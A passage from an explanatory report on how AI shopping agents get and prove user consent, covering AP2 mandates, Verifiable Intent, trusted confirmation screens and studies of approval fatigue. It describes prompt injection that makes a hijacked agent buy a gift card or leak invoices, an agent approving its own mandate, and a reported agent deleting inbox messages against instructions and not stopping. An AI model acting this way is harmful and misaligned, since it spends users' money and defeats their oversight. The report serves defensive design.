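| "Accept all" on a cookie banner, or "Allow" when the browser asks for the laptop's location | Disputed | Yes, the booking | Only if the booking requires it |
| "Pay" after the price has risen to £58 | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the user would accept |
| "Pay" after a hidden instruction has led it to add a £50 gift card | Yes | Yes, the ticket | No |

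### Buying a ticket through somebody else

People often consent through delegates. Someone who gives a friend £40 and asks them to buy a train ticket has agreed to the purchase, although the friend presses the button on the machine. The delegate can also be software. Some auction sites let a bidder enter a maximum price and then bid for them in small steps, and sellers treat those bids as the bidder's own. The fact that nobody can sue an AI agent for getting a purchase wrong affects who pays for the mistake, not whether the user agreed to the purchase.

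The user must also have delegated the purchase, and a company can't infer that from the agent's arrival on its site. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers would let AI agents search for and compare products, but only 37% would let them authorize payments. At least 19% would therefore let an agent search for and compare products but not authorize payment.

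A user who asks an agent to buy a ticket presumably consents to whatever steps the booking needs. That includes signing in, because the company requires an account, but not accepting optional cookies, because the agent can press "Reject" and still buy the ticket. Sharing the user's location is less clear, since the site may use it to suggest a departure station, but the agent could type one in. A sensible default would be for agents to grant only what the task requires and to ask the user about anything else that matters.

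The price rise is difficult because the user never set a limit. Someone with a job interview in York on Friday morning would probably pay £58, while someone who had been thinking of driving might not. The agent can guess what the user would agree to, but that guess isn't consent. It should ask, unless the user gave it a maximum price at the start.

The hijacked agent's press clearly isn't consent to the gift card. But the user did install the agent, log it in and send it to this site to buy something, so the purchase looks to the company like one the user delegated. The argument for consent is sound when its premises are true, but the company can't tell from a press whether they are.

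### Browsers have always acted for users

Web standards call the browser a "user agent", and it does act on the user's behalf. It returns cookies with each request, follows redirects, fills in saved passwords and blocks pop-ups, mostly without asking. A defender of AI agents can argue that if all of this counts as the user's doing, an AI agent is just a more capable browser, and websites have no reason to care which program pressed the button.

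An agent's gesture can count as its user's consent when a check only prevents a nuisance, such as pop-up windows, and the user is happy for the agent to deal with it. But other checks exist to make the person decide. A browser could answer its own camera prompt, but it asks because the answer should come from the user. An agent that presses "Allow" on its own initiative defeats the purpose of asking.

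The counter-reply is right about these checks, but it requires a person's decision, which someone else can carry out. A user who tells the agent "yes, let the rail site use my location" has made the decision personally. The browser's prompt can register that decision only as a press, and the agent's press would register the same way if the user had said nothing.

Browsers are also a weaker precedent than they seem, because they mostly follow fixed rules that the user can look up and change. An agent decides what to press partly by reading the page, and someone who wants a particular answer may have written part of that page.

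### How much a click still tells a seller

A press may be evidence of consent even if it isn't itself consent. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (2026), Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, writes that tapping a card or clicking "buy" used to be a "simple, visible sign of intent" that every party understood. Finextra says that when software can click, merchants lose the basic signal that "the customer was here".

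How much they lose depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how often a press happens when the user wants the purchase with how often it happens when they don't:

likelihood ratio = P(press, if the user wants it) ÷ P(press, if the user doesn't)

odds after the press = odds before the press × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person or an agent presses "Pay" in 90% of cases where the user wants what is in the basket. When only people use the site, they also press it in 1 of every 1,000 cases where they don't want the purchase, perhaps because they hit the wrong button. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900, meaning a press is 900 times as likely when the user wants the purchase as when they don't. Once agents use the site too, mistakes and hijackings raise the rate of unwanted presses to 1 in 100, and the ratio falls to 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90.

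| Chance that the user wants it, before the press | After the press, if 1 in 1,000 unwanted purchases gets one | After the press, if 1 in 100 does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 99.0% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 47.6% |

For an ordinary ticket, which the company already had good reason to think the visitor wanted, the click is still strong evidence. The bottom row represents a less expected purchase, such as a large gift card that appears in a basket with a train ticket. A click used to make it about 90% likely that the user wanted the gift card, but now the probability is close to 50%. A company could therefore reasonably accept an agent's click for routine purchases and ask the user about unusual ones.

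The average also understates the rate of unwanted presses on pages that attackers target. On a page where someone has planted a working instruction, the rate might be 1 in 2, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.8.

Adding a "Confirm" button doesn't help much when an agent is doing the pressing. If a person's slips are independent, pressing "Pay" and then "Confirm" is far better evidence of consent than pressing "Pay" alone. But an agent that presses "Pay" because of a hidden instruction will normally press "Confirm" for the same reason. The second press is then about as likely whether or not the user wants the purchase, so it adds almost no evidence of consent.

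### A signed statement in place of the click

The alternative is to have users state what they want rather than infer it from a press. They can do this with a mandate, a signed, machine-readable statement of what a user has authorized an agent to do and within what limits. Hossen's experiments with consent screens support the general idea, since a list of what the task authorized stopped the approvals that agents' clicks had let through.

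The best-known design for payments is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. One of its principles is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent, including the user's own, as a possible attacker.

AP2 splits the authorization into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card. The user's wallet, the card network and the merchant's payment processor check the payment mandate. Because of this split, the wallet doesn't need the details of what is in the basket.

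Each mandate can either authorize one exact purchase (closed) or set limits within which the agent can choose (open).

### The ticket to York with the user present

If the user stays at the laptop, they approve the exact purchase. AP2's *Flow Examples* describe a process that would work like this for the train ticket:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the rail company signs a record of the train and the price.
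2. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the signed basket, which ties them to this purchase.
3. A trusted display, which AP2 calls a trusted surface, shows the details to the user. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the display signs both mandates with the user's key.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the user's wallet. The wallet checks it and issues a token that is good only for this purchase.
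5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the rail company, which checks that the mandate matches the current basket.
6. The payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to the same basket and takes the payment. The processor and the rail company each return a signed receipt.

This is close to the dynamic linking European banks already use, but the user's signature also covers the contents of the basket. The display would therefore show the date of the ticket, which a bank's prompt does not.

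### The same ticket while the user makes lunch

If the user wants to leave, they sign the limits instead:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants and drafts open mandates. In this example they allow one ticket on any of three Friday-morning trains, from the rail company only, for no more than £45, within the next two hours. They also contain the agent's public key, so that another program can't use them.
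2. The trusted display shows these limits. The user approves them, the display signs the open mandates, and the user goes to the kitchen.
3. The agent chooses the 9:05 train at £40, and the rail company signs the basket.
4. The agent drafts closed mandates for that exact purchase and signs them with its own key.
5. The wallet checks that the amount and the payee are within the limits the user signed, and issues a token.
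6. The rail company checks the seller and the items against the user's limits. The payment and the receipts then follow as before.

The user's signature is on the limits, and the agent's is on the purchase. The agent's press on "Pay", if there is one at all, no longer proves anything that matters. These are the results for some other things the agent might try with the same mandates:

| What the agent tries to buy | Result | Who checks it |
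|---|---|---|
| The 9:05 ticket after the price has risen to £58 | Refused, because it is over £45 | The wallet |
| The 9:05 ticket and a £5 gift card | Refused, because the gift card isn't on the list | The rail company |
| The 9:05 ticket from a reseller | Refused, because the payee isn't on the list | The wallet |
| The 9:05 ticket at £44, when the 8:40 costs £32 | Accepted | Both |

The gift card is a good test because the £45 total is within the spending cap. AP2 still detects it, since every item in the basket has to match an entry in the mandate. But this check depends on the merchant, so a dishonest seller on the user's list could skip it, and the wallet couldn't detect this because it has no access to the items. The signed documents would help the user prove afterwards what had happened.

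A merchant that can't tell whether a purchase meets the limits can return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact basket. This is the right way to handle the £58 ticket if the user might still want it.

The mandates alone don't stop a hijacked agent from using one open mandate to buy two tickets at once from the same company. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the company has rejected its previous attempt, but a hijacked agent may not obey. Wallets and networks may reject the duplicate, but AP2 doesn't require them to. They should reject it anyway, because otherwise a user who set a £45 limit could be charged £90.

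AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign in the user's place, after its own software has asked the user. The user then doesn't have to set up a separate credential, but the mandate proves only that the company reported the user's approval, much as a passkey's flags prove only what the authenticator reported.

The documentation is still inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum payment in cents but gives 100.50 as an example, so a developer who misread the field could set a limit 100 times too high.

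### What Mastercard's version adds

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and published it in March 2026, designing it to work with AP2 or with other payment protocols. In Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), the draft specification, the authorization is a chain of up to three signed layers:

| Who signs | What the layer contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The card provider | The cardholder's identity and the key on their device | About a year |
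| The user's device | An exact purchase, or limits and the agent's key | About 15 minutes for an exact purchase, or 24 hours to 30 days for limits |
| The agent, if the user set limits | The final payment and the final basket | About 5 minutes |

Each layer specifies the key that must sign the next one. A bank can therefore trace a payment from the agent back to a particular cardholder without relying on the agent company's logs. The agent's layer has two parts, one with the payment for the card network and one with the basket for the merchant.

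Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, says AP2 defines how people give and share consent, and Verifiable Intent defines how to prove it. The two specifications overlap more than this suggests, because AP2's mandates are already signed evidence. Verifiable Intent's clearest additions are the link to the cardholder's identity and the fixed lifetimes. A 30-day mandate is convenient for a user waiting for a price to fall, but an attacker who hijacks the agent on day 20 can still use it. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish the task.

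Software can enforce only some of what the user signs. Under Mastercard's specification, companies verify the amount, the payee and the merchant when the agent pays, but treat descriptions such as brand, color and size as information only. Given one of the specification's examples, "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse", an agent could buy a child's racket for $290 and still be within the price limit and at the right shop.

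Mastercard's specification leaves dispute resolution out of scope, and AP2 does much the same. Neither document specifies who pays when an agent does something foolish that the mandate allowed. Fourez promises a clear audit trail that will help resolve disputes "quickly and fairly", and a signed record should help whoever decides them.

### A budget that somebody has to track

A mandate is easiest to check when it covers one purchase. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The first purchase costs $70 and is within the limit. Suppose the next two cost $90 and $80. A fourth purchase of $75 would then bring the total to $315, which is over the limit, although the card is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong.

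AP2's budget limit requires that the new amount plus everything already spent under the mandate not exceed the maximum. Someone has to keep that running total, but each shop knows only about its own sales. A wallet can add up the payments that go through it, but its total may miss some spending if the agent is also allowed to use a card from another wallet.

EMVCo (2026), the standards body for card payments, published a draft framework on September 1 that addresses this. It proposes "Intent Services", a shared system where the companies involved in a payment could register, look up and update what the user authorized. They could do this before, during and after a purchase, which should also help with refunds. EMVCo presents the system as an addition to Verifiable Intent, which would still provide the cryptographic proof.

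A shared register seems necessary for budgets and recurring purchases, but it would reduce privacy. AP2 and Verifiable Intent try to show each company only what it needs, while the register would hold what people plan to buy and how much they are willing to pay. A shop that could see the $300 limit might charge more. Privacy will therefore depend largely on who may look up which records, and the framework does at least restrict retrieval to authorized participants.

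The framework is a long way from a working system. EMVCo took public comments until September 30 and describes the document as a foundation for possible specifications. It may develop a standard way to identify the agent, which it calls Know Your Agent, and a marker showing that an agent took part in the payment. A bank could use the marker to recognize that the click probably wasn't a person's, and the mandate to decide whether that mattered.

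### FIDO's two working groups

The FIDO Alliance (2026) is trying to turn these designs into common standards, and announced on April 28 that two groups would share the work:

- **The Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group** is new. It deals with how users delegate actions to agents and how an agent can sign in for a user without holding their password or passkey. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired it at its launch.
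- **The Payments Technical Working Group** is writing specifications for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair it.

The authentication group's tasks include clearly separating actions a user starts from those an agent starts. This could eventually fill a gap in passkeys, which have no flag to indicate an agent. It could also help with the cookie banner and the location prompt, which AP2's mandates don't cover. Those mandates currently apply only to payments, although AP2's designers say the same model could apply to other actions.

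Neither group appears to have finished a standard. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both sets of specifications as under development. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, the alliance's chief executive, was still urging companies in September to establish open standards. The rail company could try AP2 today, but it couldn't expect most customers' agents to present a mandate.

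Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group together, which helps because merchants would rather not support a separate system for each. Shikiar also points to the alliance's certification programs, which test whether products follow its specifications. Certification would be especially useful for trusted displays, because a merchant that receives a signed mandate can't see the screen on which the user approved it.

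### What a valid mandate leaves open

A mandate proves what the user authorized, but it doesn't prove that the agent chose well. In the York example, the agent could pay £44 for the 9:05 when the 8:40 cost £32. The purchase would pass every check whether the agent had a good reason or an advertisement influenced it. AP2's documentation accepts this and argues that the limits at least put a strict bound on the harm. That's true, but the user sets the limits and may set them very high.

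In AP2's sample purchase, the limits leave the agent almost nothing to decide. The user authorizes one pair of a particular gold sneaker, in one size, from one shop, for up to $200 and within an hour. The agent buys the pair for $199. An attacker who hijacked this agent could do little except make the purchase the user had already authorized.

Many requests are much vaguer. AP2's documentation also describes a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The standard limits cover the seller, the items and the price, but not the distance from the stage. Unless the user approves a list of particular seats, two seats far from the stage at $500 each could be within the mandate.

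Narrow limits are safer, but they make the agent less useful. If the cheapest suitable train costs £46, an agent with a £45 limit has to interrupt the user for approval. After a few such interruptions, the user may well sign a mandate for "travel, any seller, up to £300", and a hijacked agent could then spend the full £300 at a shop the attacker controls.

The agent also drafts the mandate. If an attacker has already hijacked the agent, the draft may contain a £400 limit or an extra seller, and the user has to notice this on the trusted display. A list of limits takes more effort to read than a single price, and people often skim even the price. Displays should therefore state the worst case first, for example "This agent can spend up to £400 at any shop until Friday".

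Finally, the whole chain starts with a human-presence check. The user has to complete a biometric step before an agent can buy anything under Verifiable Intent, according to the FIDO Alliance. One fingerprint on a clear statement is much better evidence of consent than a dozen clicks on unfamiliar websites, but it is still a gesture on a device that the agent may partly control. AP2 requires ordinary code, not a language model, to run the trusted display. That rule alone doesn't stop an agent on the same laptop from clicking "Approve" in the display's window or typing a PIN there. If the agent could do that, it could sign its own mandate, and every later check would pass even though the user never gave permission.

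## Confirmation steps kept out of the agent's reach

The user who signs a mandate for the York ticket needs to do it somewhere the agent can't press "Approve". Even that isn't enough, because a hijacked agent can also get a person to approve the wrong thing. A confirmation is good evidence that a person approved an action only if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent can't give the input.
2. The agent can't alter what the person sees.
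3. The answer counts only for the exact action that the person saw.

A touch on a security key meets the first condition, but if the laptop displays the description of the purchase, a hijacked agent can show a £40 ticket while requesting a £400 one. Showing the description on a separate screen prevents this. But if the approval unlocks the rail company's checkout for ten minutes, the agent can buy the ticket and then keep buying gift cards until the time runs out.

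A signature can tie the answer to one action, as dynamic linking does for the amount and payee of a payment. For the ticket, the signature should cover the whole order and work only once. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) add in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that the details on the screen should come from a record of the agent's request, not from the agent's description of it.

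The IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an early draft that isn't a standard, has similar rules for organizations. Whoever starts an action can't approve it, and an approval that has been used or refused can't be used again. These rules help only if the agent doesn't also operate the approver's phone.

Many programming agents meet none of the three conditions. According to the introduction to HARP, a small project to improve how developers approve agents' actions, developers click "approve" in the same editor that the agent controls, and no cryptography connects the click to the action.

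### How existing designs compare

The table assumes that the agent runs on the user's laptop and hasn't broken into the approval device.

| Design | Can the agent give the input? | Can the agent alter what the person sees? | Does the answer cover only that action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button in the agent's own window | Yes | Yes | Only if other software checks |
| Security key without a screen | No | Yes, because the description is on the laptop | Only if the server ties the challenge to the action |
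| Button wired to secure hardware | No | Depends on which software draws the screen | Depends on what the hardware signs |
| Android Protected Confirmation | No | No | Yes, if the message describes the action fully |
| Signing device with its own screen | No | No, if it signs exactly what it displays | Yes, if the signature covers the whole request |
| App on a separate phone | No, unless the laptop mirrors the phone | Depends on who writes the description | Depends on the app |
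| Face liveness check alone | No, if it detects fake video | Yes, if the description is on the laptop | No |
| Liveness check with HAPS (a vendor's proposal) | No, if it detects fake video | Depends on the display | Yes, by design |

The side button on an iPhone connects directly to the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects the phone's keys, so ordinary software can't imitate the double press that confirms an Apple Pay payment. But ordinary software on the phone displays the payment details, so malware that had taken over the phone might be able to change them, although an agent on a laptop can't.

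Android Protected Confirmation also protects the screen. A payment app gives the phone a short statement, such as "Pay £40 for the 9:05 to York on Friday". Trusted UI, a part of the phone separate from Android, displays the statement and waits for an answer. If the user accepts, the app can use a key stored on the phone to sign the statement, according to Google's *Android Protected Confirmation*. The app then sends the signed statement to the company's server.

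According to Google's *Protected Confirmation*, a user's approval of a statement is reliable even if an attacker has compromised Android or its kernel. An agent that taps through Android's accessibility services therefore shouldn't be able to accept the statement or change its wording. It might be able to read the statement, since Google doesn't promise to keep it secret, but that matters much less. The app's developer still has to write a specific statement, because a signature on "Approve this purchase" would fit almost any purchase.

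This is close to an ideal confirmation for the train ticket, but few apps use it. Android's developers once marked the feature as deprecated, meaning apps should stop using it. OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a copy of the change, explains that they did so because each phone maker had to write and maintain its own screen software for the secure hardware, and app developers hardly used the result. It also describes the more common alternative, keys that work only after the user unlocks them, as less secure.

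A later change, copied in OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, undid the deprecation, which it described as inadvertent and partial. Google's developer reference, *ConfirmationPrompt*, still describes the feature but warns that the necessary hardware may not be available. A bank could therefore use it as an extra check on phones that support it, but couldn't require it of every customer.

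A signing device with its own screen doesn't depend on the phone maker. In Foundation's *x401 Approvals*, an application for the company's Passport Prime device, a website asks an agent to prove that it has a person's authority. A program on the user's computer passes the request to the device, which displays the website's identity, the action, the expiry time and any warnings. The agent gets the proof only if the user approves.

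A hijacked agent on the same computer might change the request before it reaches the device. This does little harm if the device signs exactly what it displays. For example, if the agent changed £400 to £40, the user would approve £40, and the website would reject the signature because it had asked for £400. The bigger drawback is that people have to buy and carry the device.

HumanAuth's *HARP Protocol Specification* describes a different protocol from the HARP above. It sends each approval request to an app on the user's phone, encrypted so that the service passing it along can't read it. But the platform that runs the agent writes the request. If that platform lets the agent's model describe the action, a hijacked agent can send a false description despite the encryption. The rail company, or ordinary code that reads the actual order, should write the description.

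### A live face and HAPS

A liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, rather than a photograph or a recording. iProov sells one that lights up the user's face with a single-use sequence of colors and examines the light reflected by the skin. A video from an earlier check would have the wrong colors. Software could also replace the camera's picture with a generated video, so these products need testing against fakes. The testing company Ingenium tested iProov's product this way under a European standard, according to FIDO Alliance's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test*.

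Passing such a check is good evidence that the right person is present, but it doesn't show what they are agreeing to. Gervais (2026) therefore argues in *What proof of human presence must mean* that biometric checks for agents must also link a deliberate approval to a specific action.

iProov's Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS) is an attempt to do this. McConvey (2026), in *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, describes it as a proposed protocol that binds a provider's assertion of human presence and approval to a machine-readable action. iProov published it in September with test cases and part of a working implementation, under a license that lets anyone use it, according to Gadgets Magazine's *iProov publishes HAPS framework for human approval of AI agent actions* (2026).

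HAPS is an experiment by one vendor, iProov, not an agreed standard. In October, iProov (2026) also launched the first service that complies with it, for companies that control their agents through a gateway. iProov profits if companies decide that agents' actions need a face check.

The idea is still sensible because it links the check to an action, which an ordinary liveness check doesn't do. But the company receiving the approval has to trust the provider's report, much as a website trusts a passkey's verification flag. The machine-readable action is also meant for software, while the user reads a description in ordinary language, so the approval is reliable only if the description matches the action.

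### Pauses that software enforces and pauses that a model has to remember

Agent products mostly use a simpler kind of confirmation, in which the agent stops and asks the user. How reliable this is depends on what makes the agent stop. Software outside the model can hold back an action until the user answers. If the maker instead trains or instructs the model to ask, nothing stops the action when it fails to ask.

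*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to.

Chrome's agent uses both kinds of pause. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes three occasions on which it involves the user:

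- **Sensitive sites.** The agent needs confirmation before it opens certain sites, such as those for banking or medical information. Ordinary code checks the address against a list.
- **Logins.** The agent asks before Chrome signs in with a password from Google Password Manager. The model has no direct access to the passwords.
- **Payments and messages.** The agent "will try to pause" before it completes a purchase, sends a message or does something similarly consequential. It then asks for permission or has the user complete the step.

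The check against the list is the most reliable of these, because a hidden instruction that misleads the model doesn't change the list. The promise about payments is weaker, since the agent first has to recognize that it is about to pay. A rail company's website probably isn't on a list of banks and clinics, so whether the agent asks for confirmation before buying the York ticket might depend entirely on that promise.

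Chrome has other defenses for when the pause fails. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. It receives only a summary of the action, not the web page, so a page can't give it instructions directly. Chrome also limits the sites on which the agent may click and type to those relevant to the task. This limit would help if an advertisement led the agent to an unknown reseller, but less if the agent tried to buy a gift card on the rail company's own site.

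Having the user complete the payment is better than asking them for permission, because a person then presses "Pay" and the older checks again give some evidence of human presence. The user also sees the company's real page. They still have to check the basket, which the agent filled while they were away.

A stricter rule is to keep the agent off some sites altogether. Chrome's list only triggers a confirmation prompt, which the user can approve. Anthropic lets companies limit Claude's browser extension to approved domains, which keeps the agent off every other site even if an employee would have clicked "Allow" without thinking. But someone has to keep the list of approved domains up to date, and the agent can't do useful work on sites that aren't on it.

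In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Twelve of the proposals enforced their rules without relying on an AI model's judgment. The commercial agents tended either to ask the user often or to have a model review actions, with little way for users to see or control that review. The researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode operates.

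### How often people approve something dangerous

A secure screen doesn't help if the user presses "Approve" without reading it. People who answer many similar prompts tend to stop paying attention, a problem called approval fatigue. It appears to be severe with agents that write software, which may ask for approval dozens of times a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier for checking actions blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

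Adding the human reviewers to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic ran this study to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects. People might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. In the company's usage data, real users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that they aren't very careful either but doesn't prove it, since most of those prompts are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before it starts work, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a line of code.

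Other studies of programming agents had similar findings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributed 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 cases users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time.

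### What a better prompt can do

Hossain and colleagues tested whether the content of a confirmation prompt matters. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a prompt that shows only this last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

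The 80 participants each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
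| The same facts, with a sentence stating the overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly seems to have helped, although people took about twice as long to decide. The benefit of the sentence about the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but plausible effects range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

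Even with the best prompt, participants let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the test were unsafe, and someone whose agent makes one unsafe request in a thousand will probably be much less alert. The researchers also built software that tracks where each file's contents came from and blocks actions that violate the user's instructions. For one agent, the software cut attack runs that ended in an unsafe action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while harmless runs that finished their task fell only from 104 to 100.

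### How often to ask

Asking for approval less often isn't enough to solve approval fatigue. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

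The group with rules received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but stopped only about 40% of the extra actions, compared with 60%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the extra actions they were asked about, while the group that decided on everything approved 40%. Yan can't explain the difference, and some of the approvals may have been sensible, since people may be glad that an agent phoned the airport to confirm a flight. But the study is a good reason not to assume that people will read a prompt carefully just because it is rare.

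Figures from Anthropic's experiment allow a rough comparison of different approaches. A product that asks the user to confirm every command would stop about 5% of dangerous commands late in a long session. If it asked only about commands the classifier flagged, and people refused 17% of those, it would stop about 15% (0.89 × 17%). If it blocked the flagged commands without asking, it would stop 89%. People might refuse more than 17% if warnings were rare and clearly marked, but they would have to refuse far more often to match blocking.

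Software should therefore block actions that clearly fall outside the task, such as buying a £50 gift card that nobody mentioned, and ask the user only about actions they might reasonably approve, such as buying the £58 ticket.

Asking for confirmation more often than most agents do can also help with ordinary mistakes. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents that sometimes went wrong. Tasks went 13.54% faster when people checked at a few points along the way than when they checked only at the end, because they caught errors before the agent built on them, and 81% preferred checking along the way. One participant in an earlier part of the study said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step. Checking along the way doesn't protect against an agent that hides what it is doing.

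Every prompt also delays the task when the user is away. If an agent asks 20 questions and the user takes five minutes to notice each one, the task takes 100 minutes longer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives this as a reason for the feature, since users who have to keep approving steps can't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the alternative of a sandbox, a closed environment in which the agent can't do much damage. A sandbox is safe but takes effort to set up, and an agent in one without access to the rail company can't buy a ticket.

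For the York ticket, it's probably best if the user carefully approves one mandate before leaving, on a display the agent can't operate. The mandate would limit what the agent may buy. The agent would then need another approval only for something outside those limits, and that request should go to the user's phone.

A refusal should cover more than the action on the screen. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, then watched the agent continue by another route and was unsure whether it still respected the boundary. If the user refuses a gift card purchase, the agent shouldn't be able to buy a £50 travel voucher instead.

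The product also needs a rule for when nobody answers. Yan suggests that reversible actions could go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels them. That would be reasonable for moving an email to a folder, but not for buying a non-refundable ticket, because a user who hasn't seen the question hasn't agreed to the purchase. The agent should leave the ticket in the basket, even if the cheap fare is gone before the user answers.
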